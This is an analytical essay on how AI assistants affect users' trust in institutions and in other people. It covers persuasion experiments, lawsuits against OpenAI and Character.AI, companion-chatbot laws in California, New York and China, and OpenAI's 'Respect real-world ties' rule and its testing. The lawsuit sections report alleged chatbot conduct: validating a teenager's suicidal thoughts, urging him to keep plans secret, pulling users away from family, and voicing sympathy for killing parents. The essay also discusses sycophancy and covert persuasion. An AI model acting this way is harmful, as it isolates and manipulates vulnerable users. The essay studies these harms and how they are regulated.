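AI can now out-persuade professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared it with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In another experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Having to type probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, but people also type when they use AI assistants.

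Covert persuasion seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect did not clearly grow over time. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved views about ten times as much. Dialogues about conspiracy theories have had a larger effect, averaging 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, perhaps because those theories depend on factual claims that evidence can contradict, while views on basic income depend partly on values.

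An assistant that occasionally praised the government unprompted would therefore probably change few minds in two months. But if opinion were evenly split and bell-shaped, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move about 1.4% of people from one side to the other, enough to decide a close referendum. The greater danger is an assistant that gives the answer its owner or government prefers when users ask it directly about an institution.

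### Urging trust or giving evidence

James Paterson of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that falling trust leaves young people more open to extremism, and that AI, guided responsibly, could help reverse the decline. Citing the conspiracy experiments, he recommends that policymakers use AI to weaken conspiracy beliefs and reduce the risk of political violence. Correcting a false rumour that is driving people towards violence is clearly worthwhile.

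An assistant can correct a rumour without promoting trust in whoever the rumour is about. Some conspiracies are real, and governments have reason to want citizens' trust whether or not they deserve it. In the Javanese villages Olken studied, an assistant that urged people to trust the village head might have helped to hide the money missing from road projects. A company that made its assistant promote trust in government everywhere would also be promoting trust in governments that jail journalists.

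Promoting trust in the press or in government could also look partisan. The South Carolina survey puts the press in one cluster and the government in the other, so many Americans would take a general defence of either as support for a party, which could backfire. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people warned that an AI was politically biased found it less persuasive (d = 0.31) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less to provide reliable information (d = 0.10).

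Suppose a user suspects that her government fakes its unemployment figures. An assistant could explain how the statistics agency collects the data, whether ministers can change the figures before publication, how often the agency has had to correct them and whether independent surveys match them. If ministers sacked the last director over an unwelcome figure, the assistant should mention that too. Her trust could then depend on the agency's record, as O'Neill's idea of placing trust intelligently requires. The assistant could instead urge her to trust the agency because dedicated professionals work there, but, like the reflex disclaimer about doctors, that reassurance would sound the same if the agency were corrupt.

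Giving evidence also appears to work better than urging people to trust an institution, though the support for this is indirect. In *Just the Facts*, an AI instructed only to inform people reduced false beliefs about as much as one that tried to persuade them, and about three times as much as one that tried to persuade them without evidence. None of these versions urged people to trust an institution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in which researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge about as much as using a search engine. Neither result shows that people's trust in institutions became more accurate.

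A policy of giving evidence has two difficulties. First, the company still chooses the evidence, and the truth-constrained experiment showed that a selection of mostly true claims can mislead. An assistant should therefore include the strongest evidence against its own assessment and link to sources that the institution doesn't control. This is only a partial remedy if 4% of users regularly follow the links. Second, some decisions can't wait for a review of an institution's record. If the fire service orders a user to evacuate, the assistant should tell her to go, because staying could kill her, while leaving unnecessarily would waste an evening. It can discuss the fire service's mistakes once she is safe.

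Trust in institutions also depends on things that evidence can't supply. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) lists balancing competing interests fairly and being able to take difficult long-term decisions among the main drivers of trust in government. An earlier OECD survey, quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion, found that 69% of people who felt they had a say in what government does had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who didn't. People who already like their government may also feel more listened to, so having a say may not cause all of that gap. Still, if an assistant helps a user object to a planning decision, the council has a chance to respond, and the user gets a better reason to trust or distrust it than reassurance could provide.

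Researchers could compare the two policies using public bodies that independent auditors have rated well or badly. They could randomly assign people to an assistant that urges trust in these bodies or one that sets out their records. The assistant that gives evidence should raise trust in the good bodies and lower it in the bad ones. If it raised trust in both equally, it would be promoting them regardless of their records.

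## Lawsuits and laws on chatbots that isolate users

Researchers can't ethically assign a teenager in crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse, so much of what the public knows about such users comes from lawsuits. A complaint is one-sided because the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. Its allegations aren't established until a court finds them true or the company admits them.

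The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them.

The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT became "the only confidant who understood Adam, actively displacing his real-life relationships" (quoted in Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*). The Raines also allege that it encouraged him to keep his plans secret from the people who loved him (CBS News, *OpenAI says changes will be made to ChatGPT*). By their account, he had written that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would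 find it and try to stop him.

OpenAI responded in a blog post that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also promised extra protections for users under 18. In its formal answer that November, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

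The same month, families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over deaths by suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to pull away from them and told him he owed nobody his presence just because it was a birthday. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, is a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional who alleges that ChatGPT fed delusions that put him in hospital.

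Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, faced similar claims earlier. In a Texas case described in a California Legislature analysis, the parents of a 17-year-old boy with autism tried to limit his time with a chatbot. When he told the chatbot about this, it allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents." He withdrew from his family and lost about 20 pounds. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed.

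Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families, so no court will decide whether those allegations are true. Meanwhile, the cases against OpenAI have multiplied. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Earlier that year, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in a State Senate press release that "not a single one" of the chatbot platforms had been held accountable.

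If the allegations are true, most of this conduct breaches non-interference, and an assistant could have avoided it without estimating whom anyone trusted. For example, an assistant needs no model of a boy's family to avoid talking him out of telling them he is suicidal. The Texas reply is an extreme case of judging people after hearing only one side, because a limit on screen time is hardly evidence of abuse.

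### What a court would need to find about cause

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, which covers defective design and failure to warn of a danger. In California, a plaintiff who brings such claims generally has to show that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only cause. If the same harm would have happened anyway, the defect or carelessness usually doesn't count as a substantial factor. The plaintiff has to prove that causation is more likely than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

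A plaintiff claiming isolation must prove that the chatbot drew the user away from other people and that this isolation contributed to the injury. The first is hard to prove because the user may have withdrawn before turning to the chatbot, a problem that also affects surveys of lonely chatbot users. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam became withdrawn after losing his place on the basketball team, and later moved to online schooling. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT deepened a withdrawal that had other causes, or whether he only turned to it after he had begun to withdraw.

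Trials of chatbots can't settle such a case, even if they find harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 isolated teenagers come to serious harm without a chatbot and 3 in 1,000 do with one. The chatbot then accounts for one in every three harmed users, so the probability that it caused the harm to any particular one is

(3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 0.33

If a chatbot raises the risk of harm by half, that increase alone doesn't show that it "more likely than not" caused a particular user's harm. The risk would have to more than double before statistics alone could show that. A trial that finds no average effect doesn't rule out causation either, since one user's conversations may have been nothing like the average participant's.

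Transcripts are better evidence about one person. If a boy writes that he will tell his mother tonight, the chatbot argues against it, and he never tells her, the order of events supports the first link. Adam's alleged message matters for the second link, because someone who hoped to be stopped might well have accepted help. Irwin can also testify about whom he stopped talking to and why, though his memory may be unreliable.

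OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals doesn't contradict the Raines' main allegation about trust, because a chatbot could give out a crisis line many times and still discourage a boy from talking to his parents. But the referrals would help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT wasn't what kept the Raines' son from getting help.

California passed a law in 2025 that removes a defence from civil actions, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). Companies can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that something else caused it or that the user shared the blame.

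Under these rules, lawsuits can protect trust only when its loss leads to serious injury. A woman who cuts off her sister on a chatbot's advice and regrets it two years later has lost something valuable, but she would struggle to find a legal claim that covers it. Legislators can act before anyone is hurt by forbidding chatbots to isolate users.

### What the first companion laws require

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the Chinese measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and a comparison of the three regimes by Xin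 Yanyan (辛) of Fudan University, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026).

| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that simulate a sustained human relationship | Those that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction |
| Notice that it is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, with a further notice if they seem dependent |
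| Prompts about time | Known minors, every three hours | None | All users, every two hours of continuous use |
| Crisis protocol | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | The same | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; if life is at risk, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Reports | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols | None | Safety assessments sent to provincial regulators |
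| Who enforces it | Anyone injured by a violation can sue | The state attorney general | Government regulators |
| Duty about human relationships | None | None | Companies may not aim to replace social interaction or damage real relationships by fostering dependence |

SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, along with some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. New York's narrower definition covers chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

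The two American laws also differ in enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because damages could be large.

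SB 243 lets people sue only over injuries that result from a violation, and turning a user against other people is not a violation. A chatbot could apparently comply with the law while telling a 15-year-old that his parents will never understand him, as long as it reminded him every three hours that it is artificial and gave him a crisis number when he mentioned suicide. His family would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability claims, as the Raines do.

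Supporters had broader hopes for the bill. The California Legislature's summary, *SB 243* (2025), gives the bill's purpose as addressing the risk of emotional manipulation, and the Senate Judiciary Committee later listed harm to real-world relationships among the concerns behind it. The first draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action, and legislators removed the clause. The trials of adults give this objection some support, at least for light use, but none tested children, whom the clause was meant to protect.

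Telling users that they are talking to a machine probably does little for their trust in people. Participants in the trials of companion chatbots knew they were talking to a machine, and some became attached anyway. Crisis referrals do more because they put users in touch with a person, though that person is a stranger on a helpline. The duty to refer also begins only once a user mentions suicide or self-harm, which may be long after they have stopped talking to their friends.

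### A law named after Adam Raine

California went further with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it.

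The bill came much closer to protecting trust than SB 243 had. As amended in June, it required operators to stop their chatbots from talking children out of taking worries about their health or safety to a professional or another adult, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The Raines allege that ChatGPT did almost exactly this. The wording is also well chosen because it doesn't assume that the right adult is a parent, so it covers a girl who wants to tell a teacher that her father hits her.

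The June version also barred "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and called it excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. A chatbot that kept agreeing that a boy's friends were worthless might break this rule. But prosecutors would need to show that the agreement served to increase engagement, and a chatbot can also take the boy's side because it has only his account.

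Notifying parents is harder to defend as a way of protecting trust. Under the June version of the bill, a parent with an account linked to the child's would get an alert within 12 hours if the child was at substantial risk of serious harm. For many families this could save a life. But a girl whose father hits her could be in more danger if the alert went to him, and a boy who knows his parents may be alerted might confide in nobody. The bill did require companies to tell children about the alerts, which is fairer to them but makes them less likely to confide in anyone.

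All these protections are for children. Zane Shamblin was 23 and Jacob Irwin 30, so a rule against discouraging children from talking to adults would not have covered either of them.

### China's ban on replacing social interaction

Article 10 of the Chinese measures prohibits companies from offering services whose goals include replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. The December draft called these design goals, and the final text calls them service goals. Article 8 bars services from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.

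Both provisions directly concern human relationships and apply to adults as well as children. But Article 8 describes flattery that makes users dependent and thereby harms their relationships. A chatbot that turned a woman against her sister with one confident but false diagnosis would not clearly break this rule, since she may never become dependent on the chatbot. Another clause, against manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, might apply if the regulator considered the diagnosis manipulation.

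The measures also give companies little reason to find out whether they are replacing social interaction. A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover topics such as training data, emergencies, time spent, users' ages and complaints, but it does not have to cover users' relationships. A company could therefore comply by denying that it aims to replace social interaction, even if its users were seeing their friends less each month and no one was tracking it.

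Fines under China's rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even for harm to someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is probably a stronger deterrent. Before the rules took effect, Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down tools for creating personalised companions in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen.

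Removing those tools may also keep the chatbots outside the measures, which exempt question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who used AI for companionship or support used general-purpose products. If Chinese users behave similarly, Article 8 may or may not protect a user who asks Doubao about her marriage every night, depending on how a regulator applies the exemption. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董 and 汪, 2026) criticise the measures for defining their central concepts poorly.

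### Could the state end up controlling private relationships?

A government that can punish a company for damaging real relationships has to decide which relationships deserve protection and when they have been damaged. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about leaving a husband who controls her money, it helps her plan, and her marriage ends. A regulator who wanted more marriages could call this damage, and a cautious company might have its chatbot recommend reconciliation to everyone. The measures don't limit protection to relationships that are good for the user.

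The same measures forbid content that conflicts with "socialist core values", promotes what the state calls historical nihilism or stirs up conflict between groups. Officials who enforce these rules could plausibly also have views about which friends, churches or activist groups count as healthy company. The sources on the measures don't show that officials have used Article 8 to act on such views, but the vague wording allows them to.

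The draft went further into private life by barring services from simulating the relatives of older users, which would have stopped a widower from talking to an imitation of his late wife. The final version drops this ban and encourages companionship services for older people, but it still prohibits virtual partners and relatives for minors. Whether an imitation helps a widower grieve or keeps him from his neighbours probably depends on the widower, so officials have good reason to leave the choice to him.

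Xin defends the Chinese approach. She argues that the American laws treat users as rational individuals who choose their own relationships with AI, and so neglect how vulnerable people become when attached to a chatbot, while China treats users as members of families and communities whose ties are worth protecting. She accepts that people's values conflict and that the right balance between protection and autonomy is unsettled. Her description of users' vulnerability is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that the state is well placed to judge users' relationships, particularly if it has an interest in the outcome.

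American legislators have less room to do this. Xin cites court decisions that treat computer code as speech and protect the editorial choices of social media platforms, and she thinks they make it harder to regulate how chatbots work. That difficulty limits abuse of regulation, but could also block sensible rules.

Enforcing these laws intrudes on users' privacy, because a company has to analyse users' private messages to notice extreme emotions or growing dependence. China's measures also require companies to collect an emergency contact and keep logs. California's alerts to parents depend on similar monitoring. A law meant to protect users' trust in other people could therefore give companies, and sometimes governments, records of whom those users confide in.

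A narrow rule that a chatbot must not talk users out of seeking help from other people largely avoids these problems. It doesn't require officials to decide whether a marriage is worth saving, and it would protect the woman leaving her husband if he wanted her to tell nobody. Regulators could also enforce it without reading anyone's conversations. They could pose as a boy who is thinking of telling his mother something frightening, vary the details a few hundred times, and count how often the chatbot discourages him. A legal duty to support users' relationships would be much harder to test this way, because someone would first have to decide which relationships the chatbot should support.

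## OpenAI's rule on real-world ties and how it is tested

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already includes a rule that protects the relationships of both adult and teenage users, called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI added the rule on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued the company, and published the results of a related test the same day.

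### A rule that users can't switch off

Instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sometimes conflict with what users or app developers ask for, so the document gives each instruction a level of authority. From strongest to weakest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Guidelines are easy to override. For instance, the model avoids swearing by default, but a user can change that by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule.

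"Respect real-world ties" is a root-level rule, so neither developers nor users can override it. If a company builds a companion app on an OpenAI model and instructs the model to tell users that nobody else will ever understand them, the model should ignore that instruction, even if a user wants such messages.

The ranking only determines which instruction the model should follow. OpenAI still has to train the model to follow it, and acknowledges that its products don't yet fully match the document. A company that dislikes the rule can also build its app on another developer's model.

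The assistant should help users stay connected to the world outside the chat, including users who see it as a companion. This is a duty of active support, which is unusual because most root-level rules are prohibitions. The assistant also may not engage in any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human ones. This part is close to a duty of non-interference, but the word "desire" makes it demanding. An assistant could breach it by being such easy company that a user loses interest in their friends, even if it never criticises those friends.

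OpenAI illustrates the rule with four messages and gives a good and a bad reply to each.

| User's message | Reply that follows the rule | Reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| My friends never understand me, so maybe I should stop talking to them all | A short break can be fine, but talking to nobody may feel lonelier. Could you tell them how you feel, or talk to someone else you trust? | People let you down. It might be easier to focus on what you have with me. |
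| I'm developing romantic feelings for you. Is that okay? | Yes, if they don't affect your relationships or make you withdraw from what matters | I feel it too, and I see you as the others never could |
| I'm not sure I like him anymore. Should I break up with him? | Only you can decide. When did things start to change? | Yes. If you're asking, it's already over. |
| I'm a little lonely tonight | I'm here if you'd like to talk about it, or about something else | I wish I could hold you. You are so special to me. |

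The first message is the opening case of the user who feels misunderstood. The good reply encourages the user to stay in touch with people without claiming that these friends deserve trust, and "someone else you trust" allows that they may not. But the reply doesn't ask what the friends did. Its main argument, that isolation is lonely, is a reason to see somebody but not to trust these particular friends.

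The break-up example shows that the rule doesn't favour keeping couples together. OpenAI objects to the bad reply because it answers the question for the user. That objection is fair when the user has said almost nothing about her partner, but it would be a poor guide if she had said that he hits her. None of the four examples involves a harmful relationship, and the rule relies on the word "meaningful" to exclude such relationships.

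The bad replies are also too obviously bad to help much with difficult cases. Hardly anyone would defend an assistant that tells a lonely user it wishes it could hold them. A harder case would be a user who has described a friend's betrayal in detail, has already tried talking to her, and asks whether to try again.

The rule is about relationships and doesn't mention trust in experts or institutions. For legal, medical and financial questions, the Model Spec tells the assistant to give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, with a short disclaimer or a suggestion to see one. Developers can override this instruction. No rule specifically covers trust in courts, the press or government. The closest are an instruction to present information objectively, which users can change, and a ban on steering users through tactics such as selective emphasis. So OpenAI protects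 trust in friends and family most firmly, although they are usually the people an assistant knows least about.

### Teenagers and the newest version

In December 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. ChatGPT should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour.

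According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the assistant should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians, other trusted adults or professionals when a credible risk arises. This is stronger than the clause in California's SB 1119 that barred chatbots from talking children out of confiding in an adult. OpenAI revised its guidance on relational interactions with teenagers in August 2026.

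These principles depend on knowing who is a teenager. When OpenAI announced them, it was starting to use a model that estimates users' ages, and it said it would treat people as under 18 when it wasn't confident of their age. Adults wrongly treated as under 18 would have to prove their age to get the adult version.

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the document's five underlying values, now stated as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on memory, personalisation and human agency, but no change to the rule on real-world ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found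 the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

The emphasis on human agency could affect how OpenAI applies the rule. Human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user has less agency in this sense if they lose the ability to make friends, but also if their assistant won't accept that they would rather be alone.

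Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The four older examples on real-world ties have the same weakness.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company tests for what it calls emotional reliance. OpenAI first wrote a taxonomy that separates healthy use from worrying use. The main warning sign is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The taxonomy also describes good and bad replies to people who show such signs, and OpenAI used it to train and score the model.

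OpenAI then estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are difficult to count. If 1,500 users in a million are attached, and the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, it adds about 1,000 false cases. It also misses anyone whose attachment doesn't show in what they type. For example, it might never flag someone who takes every problem to ChatGPT in a businesslike tone and no longer thinks of asking a friend.

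OpenAI reported three results for the updated GPT-5, which it had released on 3 October 2025:

| Conversations | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult ones, scored by software | The August version of GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
| Difficult ones, judged by clinicians (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Recent real use | The August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short (estimated) |

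OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 97% doesn't mean that 3% of ordinary replies break the rule. This is a sensible approach, because a test can't measure much improvement if the model already gets nearly everything right.

The clinicians' result seems less impressive than the software's. If the clinicians had objected to 3% of the new model's replies, a 42% reduction would mean they had objected to only about 5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is unlikely to have done that well on conversations where the August version of GPT-5 failed half the time. The clinicians were probably stricter than the software, or they saw harder conversations.

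The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health emergencies, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71-77% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random. They would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A common way to correct for this is

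κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 74% observed agreement, κ is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38, which researchers usually call fair. OpenAI used the same word for its clinicians' agreement. A score of 97% therefore means that the software nearly always found the replies consistent with OpenAI's guide, although experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

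Testing a model with the same guide used to train it also misses anything the guide leaves out. For example, if the guide doesn't cover whether the assistant asks what a friend actually did, the model won't learn to ask and the test won't reveal the gap. The codebook that Jia and colleagues used for political posts had a similar problem.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the test as a baseline for later models. OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases. Those later tests matter more to today's users because OpenAI retired GPT-4o and that generation of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

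### A compliant reply is not a changed life

When a user says they prefer talking to AI over talking to real people, OpenAI teaches its models to reply that the assistant is there to add to the good things people provide, not to replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. This reply complies with the rule. The test would give the assistant full marks whether the user then phones a friend or keeps chatting until midnight and gets an equally good reply the next evening.

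To find out what happens to users, OpenAI would need a different kind of audit.

| Audit | What it examines | Who can run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted or simulated conversations | Replies to invented users | Anyone with access to the assistant | How real users react |
| Classification of real logs | What users and the assistant wrote | The company, or researchers it admits | Life outside the chat, and what would have happened without it |
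| Randomised trial | Differences in users' lives after weeks or months | The company, or researchers with their own chatbot | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

Scripted conversations are the least expensive way to test the rule. By February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had begun using difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the Model Spec. Outsiders can run similar tests. SpecEval, a framework that Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues published in 2025, uses one language model to write prompts aimed at each of a company's published rules and another to judge the answers. The team tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The tests predate OpenAI's rule on real-world ties, but the method would suit it well.

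Such audits are good at catching flagrant violations and checking whether a new model is worse than the last. An auditor should test the app people use, because Klem and Peters got quite different verdicts through the developer interface.

With a fixed script, the simulated user also can't argue with the model's replies. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back, so an auditor might get a more realistic result by having a language model play the user for fifty exchanges. But the result would then depend on how well that model imitates a lonely person.

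Real logs avoid this problem and can reveal harms that nobody thought to script, such as Claude treating users' doubts as signs that they were minimising abuse. OpenAI's estimates of 0.15% and 80% come from this kind of audit. A company could also check whether the same users mention fewer people over time. But fewer mentions could mean either that someone has lost touch with their friends or that they no longer have quarrels to report. Reading months of private messages to find out would also be a serious intrusion.

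Neither of these audits has a comparison group. If attached users see less of their friends each month, they might have done so without ChatGPT. Only a randomised trial can establish whether ChatGPT is the cause, and OpenAI's announcement of its results doesn't include one.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers want to know whether following the rule makes users trust the people they know more. They give one group an assistant that follows it and another group one that doesn't, then survey both groups some months later. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

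n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% level, at which an assistant with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning that the trial should detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.20, about the size of the effect of sycophantic advice on people's satisfaction with their social lives,

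n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

so the trial needs about 784 people in total. If 30% of them drop out before the final survey, the researchers have to start with 560 per group. Several of the trials of companion chatbots had far fewer.

The required sample would probably be larger because the rule matters only in some conversations. If half the participants used the assistant only for spreadsheets and recipes, an effect of 0.20 on the others would average 0.10 over the whole group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, to 1,568 people per group. Researchers could avoid much of this increase by recruiting only people who already ask the assistant for personal advice.

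Studying the most attached users is a bigger problem. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a trial with 784 typical users would include about one of them, so it could find no average effect and we would still know nothing about the people the rule seems most intended to protect. Finding 784 such users would require screening more than 520,000 people, even if every one who qualified agreed to take part. Only the company that runs the assistant could realistically do that.

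Only OpenAI, moreover, could properly test the rule on its current models. Outside researchers can write their own instructions for those models, but a root-level rule is supposed to override them, so researchers can't reliably create a comparison group without the rule. They could run a similar trial on an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. That would show what such a rule can do, but not how it affects someone who has used ChatGPT for two years and whose assistant remembers much of what they have told it.

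To run a trial inside ChatGPT, independent researchers would need OpenAI to randomly assign participants to different versions and let the researchers survey them. They would also need a count of how often each participant encountered the behaviour being tested, which OpenAI could supply without the researchers reading anyone's messages. The researchers should have the right to publish the result, whatever it is.

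Giving some users an assistant that is allowed to turn them against their friends would be hard to justify. A more ethical trial would keep the ban on such behavior for everyone and vary only how often the assistant suggests talking to other people. The survey could ask participants whom they would turn to about money, health or a family quarrel, which would measure trust much more directly than a loneliness score does.

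Models also change faster than friendships do. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT a little over four months later, so a six-month trial of that update would not have finished in time. Researchers would do better to test a behavior that OpenAI can carry over between models, such as suggesting that users talk to other people, than to test a particular model.

### Adults who would rather talk to an AI

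Some adults enjoy an AI's company and don't want it to send them back to other people. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained of "losing a friend overnight", according to the Taipei Times (2025). One regular user said the old version's warmth had gotten them through very bad times.

Most societies let adults choose solitude. If a retired man prefers to spend his time with books and a dog, a bookseller who kept urging him to join a club would be a nuisance. Someone who has found people exhausting for forty years may know exactly what they are giving up.

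OpenAI's own principles partly support this objection. The company prefers defaults that users can override, to avoid being paternalistic, yet it made this rule impossible to override. The October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

One reply is that a preference should count for less if the product helped create it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to a warmer chatbot became more interested in having a future AI companion. People also tend to choose flattering assistants, and often think those assistants are objective. A user's preference for AI company may therefore rest partly on a mistake about what they are getting.

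This is a good reason for an assistant to tell the user what they may be overlooking, but a much weaker reason to overrule them. The new Model Spec has similar guidance for a user who might regret sending an angry email. The assistant can point out the consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This reply doesn't apply to a user who understands what they are giving up and still prefers the assistant.

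A second reply is that withdrawing from people affects others. If a father spends every evening with a chatbot, his children lose time with him that they never agreed to give up. So it makes sense for OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance to include neglected obligations. But the argument is much weaker for people with no dependants. Friends may miss someone who stops coming to dinner, but they aren't entitled to that person's time, and few of us would want a company to enforce such a claim.

 

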